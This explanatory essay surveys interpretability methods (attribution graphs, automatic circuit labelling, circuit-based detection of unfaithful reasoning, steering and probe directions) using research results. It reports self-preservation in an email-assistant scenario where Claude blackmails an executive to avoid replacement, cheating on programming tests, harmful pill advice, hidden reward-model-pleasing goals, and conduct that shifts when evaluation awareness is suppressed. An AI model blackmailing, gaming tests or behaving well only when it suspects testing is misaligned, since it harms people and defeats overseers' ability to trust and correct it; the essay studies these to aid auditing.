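When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answers "Chocolate". It had been directly trained to suggest chocolate in recipes, and the bias features mattered much less here. They raised the score of "chocolate" only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Features for herbs and other ordinary cooking terms promoted "chocolate" directly and more strongly. The researchers infer that training had taught the model to suggest chocolate in any recipe, in addition to the more general strategy.

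Even so, steering the bias features negatively changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". This doesn't contradict the graph. Suppose the logit of "chocolate" is 1 higher than that of "vegetables", and the bias features contribute 0.5 to it. Removing the features would leave "chocolate" ahead by 0.5. Setting them to minus two times their normal activity would lower its logit by 1.5, so "vegetables" would win. The experiment shows that the bias features can affect the answer, but not that the model would have answered differently without them. Setting them to zero would test that.

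The same caution applies to the other two results, though their effects are large and specific. A useful control would inhibit equally active features that also appear in every chat but are unrelated to reward models. If that also stopped the odd endings, the effect might come from disturbing the chat format. The researchers also knew the hidden goal in advance, so they could look for features related to it. Finding a goal that nobody had described would be harder.

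Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could search for any features tied to the chat format, since these may reveal a model's most ingrained tendencies. Auditors can use a feature's constant presence to decide where to look, but to learn whether it affects a particular reply, they have to test it on that reply.

### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Outside researchers have since tried the method on open models. A mechanism already worked out by other means makes a good test, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses one from GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and others showed that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, and that the boundary moves with the starting year.

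Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. The graph contained features related to comparing numbers. One is often active just before a later year in a passage full of dates, and it also responds to a date in Roman numerals. The researchers also found features for odd and even numbers, which they hadn't expected.

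The results only partly matched the earlier account. The researchers tested about a hundred starting years to see how each feature's effect depended on the year. One of the most influential features promoted high numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years from 06 to 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. The neurons in the earlier study systematically covered the whole range. The features in the replication look more like pieces of the comparison, or entries in a table, perhaps because the researchers chose them from a graph for a single year. The replication supports using graphs to find relevant parts of a mechanism, but not inferring the general rule from one graph.

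### Letting language models describe the graph

In all these cases, people decided what the features meant and which ones belonged together. *ADAG* (the name stands for "automatically describing attribution graphs") hands most of this work to software. It traces the model's own MLP neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues did in their Llama version of the Dallas study, and works out two profiles for each neuron on each prompt:

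$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activity, $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of a possible next token. The first profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. An algorithm then groups neurons that are similar in both profiles, which separates neurons with the same inputs but opposite effects.

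*ADAG* also gives a reason to doubt labels based only on the words where a feature is most active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. In deeper layers, the relevant words were often further back.

One language model writes a description of each group from its profiles, and another predicts the profiles from the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because they were the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. Still, it suggests that automatic labels can be about as good as human ones for this purpose.

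The pipeline also grouped neurons involved in questions about state capitals into 64 clusters on its own. Some of these clusters made sense when tested. For example, when the correct answer was Atlanta, Llama gave "Georgia" a higher probability. Switching off a cluster automatically labeled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the most likely answer, with a probability of 43.6%.

A harder test used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking several pills at once. *ADAG* grouped the neurons active on 150 variants of the prompt into 20 clusters. The researchers then switched each cluster off or doubled its activity on the original prompt, and had another model judge 50 replies for each change. Without any change, 28% of the replies were harmful.

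| Automatic label | Correlation with harmful replies across variants | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters behave as their correlations predict. One responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards safe advice. The other responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice, and makes harmful replies more likely. Switching off the "pills" cluster also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%, but that is too few to explain the jump to 88%.

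The other three show that labels and correlations can both mislead. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard and is more influential on prompts that produce less harm, but switching it off eliminated the harmful replies. "Urgent medication reminders" shows the same reversal, and the researchers think it may be needed for following instructions in general. Switching off "Unsafe pill advice framing" made harmful replies more common, and so did doubling it. Someone who read only the labelled graph would have predicted several of these results wrongly.

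### Using circuits to detect unfaithful reasoning

Tracing can expose unfaithful reasoning, such as a cosine that Haiku worked out backwards. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a program that uses circuits to flag such reasoning automatically in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tracing every token of a long answer takes too much memory, so CIE-Scorer first picks a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where substituting another word changes what comes next. It then builds a small circuit for each sentence from these tokens.

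A neural network turns each circuit into a vector. A second vector for the sentence is an average of the model's internal activity at layer 15 while processing the text. The detector links the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of vector, and measures how far apart they are:

$$d = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i - y_k \rVert^2\right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

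The vectors $x_i$ and $y_k$ stand for sentences in the two graphs, and $A$ and $B$ contain the strengths of the links between sentences. The matching $\pi$ pairs sentences from one graph with sentences from the other, and $\alpha$ sets how much the links count compared with the sentences. Training makes this distance small for reasoning that people labelled faithful and large for reasoning they labelled unfaithful. A new answer counts as unfaithful if its distance is above a threshold.

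CIE-Scorer classified 69% of answers correctly on logic questions and 78% on questions about common misconceptions. It scored 77% and 78% on algebra and biology, but the paper's tables disagree about which score belongs to which subject. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 53% on logic, 61% on misconceptions, 74% on algebra and 70% on biology. CRV, an earlier circuit-based method, scored 68% on misconceptions and 63% on algebra, and ran out of memory on logic and biology.

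High accuracy in these results means agreement with human judgements, not with a record of how Llama actually reached its answers. People assigned the labels using criteria such as whether the reasoning seems to justify an answer already chosen. A case like the cosine, where the text looks fine and only the internal route is wrong, could easily have the wrong label. CIE-Scorer also trains on these labels, unlike most of its competitors. A simple classifier trained on the same labels with only the layer-15 activity would show how much the circuits add.

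The detector's success also depends partly on the subject. When Shen and colleagues trained it on misconceptions and tested it on logic, it kept about 90% of the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) it got when trained on logic. In most transfers to or from algebra, it kept less than half. A general sign of unfaithful reasoning should transfer better, so the detector may be learning what unfaithful answers look like in each subject.

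## What changing a representation during generation adds

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a representation on a fixed prompt and looked at one prediction. They can also keep applying the change while the model generates text. Each new token then depends on both the altered activity and any earlier tokens generated under the same change. This lets researchers measure the effect on a whole answer.

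### Steering, clamping and swapping

To *steer* a model, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one or more layers, usually at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction chosen in advance and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. The most common way to get $v$ is to average the model's activity over texts with some property and subtract the average over texts without it. The model's weights stay the same, and the extra computation is one addition per token and layer.

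*Clamping* holds a feature at a chosen value $c$. If the feature's current activation is $a$ and its decoder vector is $d$, then

$$h' = h + (c - a)\,d$$

Suppose a "Turkish" feature has an activation of 3 for the invented Turkish user and 0 for a French one. Steering by 3 raises these activations to 6 and 3, while clamping at 3 sets both to 3. Clamping at 0 is an ablation. *Swapping* clamps one feature down and another up, as when Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching to replace Texas with California.

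### What a probe and a trace leave open

Adding $\alpha v$ to a layer's activations changes the score of a linear probe at that layer with weights $w$ by exactly $\alpha(w \cdot v)$, regardless of what the model then writes. We can therefore confirm that steering worked from the model's answer, but not from that probe's score. Steering is also tested on the original model, whereas the edges of an attribution graph describe a replacement model.

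Amplifying a representation during generation tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, and suppressing it tests whether it is necessary. But suppression often pushes the representation below zero, and a large negative push may do more than remove it.

A researcher can also vary the strength of the steering and plot a dose-response curve. Suppose the logit of "menemen" starts 2 below that of "omelette", and each unit of steering raises it by 1 relative to "omelette". If these are the only two candidates, four units of steering raise the probability of "menemen" from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and then 88%. This curve bends even though the logit difference rises linearly, so a bend doesn't show that the model has a threshold. A curve that rises and then falls is more informative, because it suggests that the steering has started to affect something else.

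Measuring whole answers captures behaviour that can't be seen in any single token, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. It also mixes the direct effect of steering on later words with the effect of the earlier words that steering changed. Once steering has made the model write "Menemen", the recipe will probably call for eggs and tomatoes even if the steering stops. To separate the two effects, a researcher could stop steering after the first word, or keep steering but force the original first word, and see whether the rest still changes.

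### Why the best direction for reading may steer poorly

Training sets a probe's weights to tell two classes apart, whereas a steering vector has to carry the model from one class to the other. The two directions can differ even when the activity has only two numbers. Let these numbers average $(0, 0)$ for false statements and $(2, 0)$ for true ones, so that only the first number depends on truth. Both also vary for other reasons, and this noise is correlated:

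$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the noise is normally distributed and the two classes are equally common, the best possible linear probe points along

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

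The probe puts a large negative weight on the second number, which has the same average in both classes. This number helps because the probe can use it to cancel most of the noise in the first number. When the second number is 1 above its average, the first is probably about 0.8 higher than truth alone would make it, so the probe subtracts that amount. This probe is right 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a probe that uses only the first number.

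Suppose we steer with the probe's direction, scaled so that the probe's score rises by as much as it differs between the average false and the average true statement. We then add about $(1.22, -0.98)$. This moves the first number only 61% of the way from false to true and also shifts the second number, which truth doesn't affect. If later layers use only the first number, steering has 61% of the full effect. Anything that depends on the second number changes as a side effect. Adding the difference in means, $(2, 0)$, would have turned the average false state into the average true one.

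The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the difference in means. That angle is 39° here, but it can be much larger in a model with thousands of correlated dimensions. At 80°, the fraction would be 3%.

The probe's direction could still be the better one for steering. If later layers cancel the noise in the same way, they also read along $(1, -0.8)$, and a push of a given length has the most effect in that direction. The statistics of the activity don't show what later layers read, so researchers have to test both directions.

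### True and false statements in LLaMA 2

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an early comparison of this kind on two LLaMA 2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on the residual stream at the end of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". One kind of probe used logistic regression, and another, the mass-mean probe, used the difference in means. They then tested both directions on a different subject, claims about what Spanish words mean. The prompt gave two such claims labelled true or false, followed by a third for the model to label.

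The researchers added the direction at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. A score of 0 means the model's answer didn't change. A score of 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence it has for actual true statements, or treated true statements as false with the same confidence it has for actual false ones.

| Probe trained on | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
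|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

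The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the difference-in-means direction had several times the effect. In the 70B model most of that advantage disappeared, and logistic regression did slightly better at turning true into false. So probe directions do not always steer badly.

A difference in vector length may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction as in the two-number example, so that the probe's score would change by the same amount. This makes the logistic regression vector shorter whenever the two directions differ (1.56 against 2 in the example). It might have done better at equal length.

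The probes in the last two rows were trained without truth labels, to distinguish likely endings of non-factual text from unlikely ones. They classified truth worse than chance on several sets of statements, yet their difference in means still moved the 13B model's answers more than halfway. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. A direction that makes a model output "true" may therefore represent something else that usually accompanies truth.

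### Do the features closest to a probe carry its effect?

In the study of Gemma 2 9B described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of a probe direction's effect comes from the sparse features closest to it. They had instructed the model to answer factual questions falsely, and their truth direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). They compared removing the entire direction from the residual stream with removing sets of 16 sparse features. As before, "shared" features are those that rank highly both for alignment with the probe and for how sensitive the answer is to them.

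| Removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The direction clearly matters, but removing the features most aligned with it had only about a third of the effect of removing the whole direction. One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with activation $f$ and decoder vector $d$ adds $f\,(w \cdot d)$ to the probe's score, so a feature with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes four times as much as one with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 1. Removing the features in the second row, which the researchers selected using both alignment and activation, had nearly as much effect as removing the whole direction.

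Inactivity can't be the full explanation, though. Removing the closest features took away more of the residual stream than removing the shared ones (13.9% of its length against 5.7%) and shifted the probe's score about three times as much, yet it flipped fewer answers. The closest features were active and affected the probe's score, but removing them usually didn't change the model's answer.

The table is not a breakdown of the 18.1%. Removing a feature removes its whole decoder vector, including the part perpendicular to the probe, so some of the flips may have nothing to do with the probe's direction. The effect of the shared features rose to 31% of answers with 96 features but fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

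In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The removal reduced the model's tendency to answer "True" but didn't make it honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. All the outputs were still valid answers, which is evidence against general damage, but the results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary of features.

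### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test whether a model misbehaves by placing it in invented situations where it could do so. If the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure this effect by suppressing internal representations related to being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers took their steering vectors from sparse features and from pairs of contrasting texts, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real.

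In one test, conducted partly in French, the model managed an industrial site without supervision. Without steering, it responded that the situation looked like a test and declined to continue. When a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" was inhibited, it continued the task and kept maximising production after learning that the site was poisoning the water supply of nearby communities. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later review on LessWrong, reports that subtracting evaluation awareness raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8% overall.

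This shows that inhibiting the feature can change behaviour. The researchers also asked whether such features affect behaviour without intervention. They took 100 invented prompts that offered a chance to misbehave, sampled ten responses to each, and recorded the activity of four features related to evaluation. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, this activity predicted misalignment weakly, but better than chance. Activity measured on the prompts alone was an even weaker predictor, but still better than chance. The prompt-only result is more convincing evidence of a cause, because activity during a response might only reflect what the model has already written.

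Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour. This seems right, and it is more useful than the steering result alone. Even with these representations inhibited, the model behaved at least about as well as its predecessors, which suggests that its good conduct didn't depend mainly on recognising tests, as the industrial example might have implied. The effect of recognising a test also needn't involve deception, since it might simply remind the model of its principles.

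Work on other models also shows that the amount of control varies. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering towards evaluation made open models mention it more often. The average judge score rose by up to about 0.7 in Olmo3 7B Think, but only by about 0.2 in the 32B version. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared steering with adding a sentence to the system prompt that said whether the situation was an evaluation. In a model trained to produce a marker tied to evaluation, the sentence changed the marker's frequency more than any steering vector did. Adding a sentence may control the model better but, like any change to the prompt, it doesn't test a particular representation.

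By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with representations of emotion concepts. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The vector for an emotion is the model's average activity on its stories minus the average across all emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties, they removed from the vectors the main directions along which the model's activity varies on emotionally neutral text. They expressed steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average norm.

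In the best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant called Alex. It learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In one version of this scenario, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs without steering.

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
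| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering with other emotions tests whether any strong emotion would have the same effect. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so a general shift towards negative feeling can't explain the results in the table. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model also expressed fewer moral reservations.

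As steering toward "angry" grew stronger, the blackmail rate rose to a peak at 0.025 and then fell. At 0.1, the model no longer acted strategically enough to blackmail and sometimes told the entire company about the affair. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. Judged by the blackmail rate alone, these runs would look like an improvement.

The researchers found similar effects on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Across seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% when they steered towards it. Steering towards "calm" instead of away from it lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. On one task, steering towards "desperate" made the model write code that checked ten entries of a list and assumed that the rest followed the same pattern. The model's text showed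 no sign of desperation, so a reader could not have told from it that this representation had changed the result.

Steering also had side effects. Pushing the model towards "loving" or "calm" made it agree too readily with users' mistaken beliefs, while pushing it away from those emotions made it harsher. Turning up "calm" to prevent blackmail would probably also make the model flatter users more.

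Sofroniew and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the model uses these representations without steering. Versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail also activated the "desperate" vector more, even before the model began its response. In a separate experiment on the model's stated preferences among 64 activities, they measured how each emotion's natural activity correlated with the model's preference for an activity, then steered with 35 of the vectors. The more strongly an emotion's activity correlated with preference, the more amplifying that emotion tended to increase preference (correlation 0.85).

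This is good evidence that the vectors aren't just arbitrary ways to change the model's behavior, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A more threatening email could increase both the "desperate" vector's activity and the blackmail without one causing the other. A more direct test would keep the email the same and set the vector's activity to its level on a less threatening version.

### A model can be moved by a direction that it never uses

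These results raise a general objection, which a three-number network makes precise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network that takes an input $x$ and computes

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Without steering, the output always equals $x$ and comes entirely from $h_3$. The first number, $h_1$, never affects the output. The second, $h_2$, is *dormant*, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it never changes during normal operation. Steering along $h_2$ raises the output by 2 for every unit of strength, which gives a perfectly straight dose-response curve, but we can't learn from that curve how the network normally works.

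Removal tests guard against this mistake. Clamping $h_2$ at its usual value of 0 changes nothing, while fixing $h_3$ stops the output from following the input. Checking natural variation helps too, as in the Sonnet 4.5 study, since a number that never varies can't explain differences in behaviour. (The bias features that were active in every chat are a reminder that a constant signal can still be necessary.)

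A less obvious problem arises when a researcher copies only one direction of the activity from another run, even though the copied value is one that occurs naturally. Take a run with $x = 1$, where $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and another with $x = 5$, where $h = (5, 0, 5)$. Along the direction

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\; 1,\; 0)$$

the two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$. Copying that component into the first run adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives

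$$h = (3,\; 2,\; 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is exactly what the second run would produce, although $h_3$, the only number that normally determines it, still has its old value. The copied difference came from $h_1$, which can't affect the output. Because the direction $v$ combines $h_1$ with $h_2$, copying along $v$ also changed $h_2$, which does affect the output but is normally 0 in both runs. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together would not have changed the output, because $h_2$ would have stayed at 0.

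Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. They trained a direction in the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP so that copying it from a sentence with the names in the other order would make the model prefer the wrong name. Copying this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Copying all the hidden neurons of that MLP, which includes the direction, had no such effect (−8%). The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but an output of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions can't affect the output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%.

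Makelov and colleagues' method did succeed in the residual stream after the same layer. A direction learned there reduced the preference by 140.7%, which means the preference usually reversed, and the reduction was still 127.5% after an analogous removal. Earlier research had found that the model passes information about the order of the names through this point. They conclude that such experiments are more reliable in the residual stream than inside an MLP. They also think dormant paths explain why researchers can edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

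In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition can count even sensible explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice result from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The three-number network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer makes $v$ the faithful direction and $h_3$ part of a dormant pair. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a model's components are its natural parts or just one way of dividing it up.

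### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that doesn't depend on settling this. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the states of two runs at some point, and let $g$ give the effect of a small change there on the output. If perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ together make up the state, then to a first approximation

$$g \cdot \Delta = \sum_k (g \cdot d_k)(d_k \cdot \Delta)$$

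The effects of copying the parts add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the three-number network, copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has an effect of 0, because the part along $v$ contributes $+4$ and the part perpendicular to it contributes $-4$. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and this doesn't make the part a purer version of the concept.

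When researchers train a direction to have as much effect as possible, it often changes the output much more than a real change in the input would. On one set of film reviews in Qwen2.5 0.5B, applying such a direction to the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review. In tests on fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the real swap. Most of the excess disappeared, so it had come mainly from the objective and not from the model.

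The same comparison is useful for steering. In the menemen example, changing the user from French to Turkish raised the logit difference by 6. If a steering vector raises it by 18, the vector has a stronger effect than the user's nationality does, but that doesn't mean it captures nationality three times as well.

### Six times the normal activation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the graphs for the three prompts shared features for opposites. When they inhibited these features and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. However, steering may put a model in states it doesn't normally enter, especially at high strengths.

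This result required setting the synonym features to six times their activation in the original synonym prompt. The output switched at about four times that activation, with little difference between the languages, so swapping in the features at their normal strength wasn't enough to change it.

A partial reply is that the transcoder may miss part of the "opposite" signal, so the inserted features have to outweigh what remains after the swap. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the antonym features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend. Random damage is also unlikely to explain such a specific result. Features for saying "large" became less active, earlier features stayed the same, and the answer was a suitable synonym in the right language, including French.

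I find this convincing evidence that later parts of the model can apply the instruction "synonym" to words in several languages. It is much weaker evidence about how much these features determine the answer on an ordinary prompt.

A push can be unnaturally strong even when its strength is a small number. Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.05 for the blackmail results in the table and 0.5 for the experiment on preferences. If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. A push of 0.05 is about three times that, and a push of 0.5 is about 32 times. Real activity isn't spread evenly, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why the strength of a push should be compared with the natural range along the same direction, and not just with the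 length of the whole vector.

### Controls

To show that a "Turkish" direction affects recipes, a researcher first needs to compare it with random directions of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. This control is necessary but often easy to pass, because most random directions do very little. Directions for related concepts provide a stricter test. If adding a "French" direction led to menemen recipes just as often, the effect would have little to do with being Turkish.

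The researcher also takes off-target measures, which are expected to stay the same. The steered model should still give the right oven temperature, solve arithmetic problems and write complete sentences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that steering made Qwen3 32B return empty responses at some strengths and layers. A fall in any unwanted behaviour at those settings would be meaningless. Anthropic's experiments on inhibiting evaluation awareness, described in a February 2026 system card, included a test of biology knowledge. In their experiment on preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered on only half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control.

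To estimate the natural range, the researcher can record the direction's activity over a few thousand ordinary conversations and choose strengths that keep the steered activity between, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles. Stronger pushes can still be informative, but they test how the model behaves outside its usual range. Keeping one direction within its range doesn't guarantee a natural state, because that value may never occur alongside the rest of the model's activity. This happened in the two-run example above, where copying a normal component produced an abnormal state.

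It also helps to check beforehand that the behaviour varies with the property at all. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) did this for a small Japanese model. A probe for situations that call for an indirect refusal was 95% accurate, but changing the situation changed the model's preferred reply in only 43% of cases. Braun attributes this to the test items, which mixed up politeness with reply length. For sentences with an unstated subject, the probe did no better than chance at the last token of the prompt, but the preferred reply changed in 77% of cases. A steering vector computed from the first probe's data might mostly control length, and there may be no linear direction at that token for steering the second property.

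## Planning ahead as a question for probes, traces and interventions

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It may have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line, or it may have written the first six words without planning an ending and then found a word that fitted. The finished couplet looks the same either way. Researchers have tested many models for this kind of planning with probes, traces and interventions, so it is a good example for showing what each kind of evidence adds.

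### Information about the future that a probe can read

Probes can often predict words that a model hasn't written yet, but this isn't enough to show that the model planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos doesn't require planning.

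Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways information about the future can get into a model's activity. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at position 10 that is useless there but will help at position 15. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps most at position 10 also happens to help at position 15. A probe for this information could succeed in either case.

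To separate them, they changed how the model learns. Ordinary training adjusts the weights along

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The terms with $j > i$ reward a computation at one position for reducing errors at later ones. *Myopic training* drops those terms. A myopic model can still leave breadcrumbs, but nothing in its training encourages pre-caching, so the gap between its performance and an ordinary model's measures how much pre-caching matters.

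Wu and colleagues first used an artificial task. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$. It usually has to return that number, but with probability $p$ it must instead return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer does much better if it computes each sine in advance. With $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), yet the ordinary model still learned to compute them in advance. Its normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from $x$, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship.

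On ordinary text, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with scale and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, so the same probe result could have different explanations in a small model and a large one. Pre-caching also does not require planning, since a model can store a sine value for later use without having determined any of its later output.

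How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) measured how much information a model's activity before its next output contains about later tokens. The information faded steadily with distance when models generated strings from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high on a path-finding task, where it helps to work backwards from the goal.

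### Upcoming events in stories

Single tokens are arguably the wrong unit for a story. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked at events instead. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another language model picked out 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether the change happened inside a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the types of upcoming events.

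The probes were scored by average precision. A perfect probe scores 1, and a predictor that ignores the story scores roughly the fraction of examples that have the label. The probes beat this baseline by 0.19 to 0.28 for the next event, and in every model they beat it significantly for each of the next four events. But breadcrumbs could explain this. If two characters have just quarrelled, the model needs to represent the quarrel to write the next sentence, and a quarrel also makes another scene between the same characters more likely.

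Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on numerical summaries of the story so far, produced by a separate text-embedding model. The probes on hidden states outperformed both of the main text-only predictors by 0.04 to 0.09 for the next event, but did not reliably outperform them for any later event. The longer horizon is therefore not evidence that the hidden states contained more about the story than an outside reader could infer from the text. Even the advantage for the next event may exist only because a model's activity already contains its predictions for the next few words, and the gap between one event and the next averaged just 344 characters.

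Steering tests whether a probe's direction affects what the model writes. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the researchers added or subtracted the probe's direction for social events at every token of a new story. At 16 times the direction's natural spread, adding it raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At 32 times the spread, the changes were +26 and −33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories written with the direction added contained no events at all. In Gemma 4 31B, whose probes were the most accurate of the four models, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share at high strengths, and much of the text degenerated.

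Pushing along this direction can evidently shift OLMo's stories. But the push was strong and acted throughout the story, so it doesn't show that the state at the end of one event normally determines the next. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their findings as compatible with planning rather than as evidence of a dedicated planning process.

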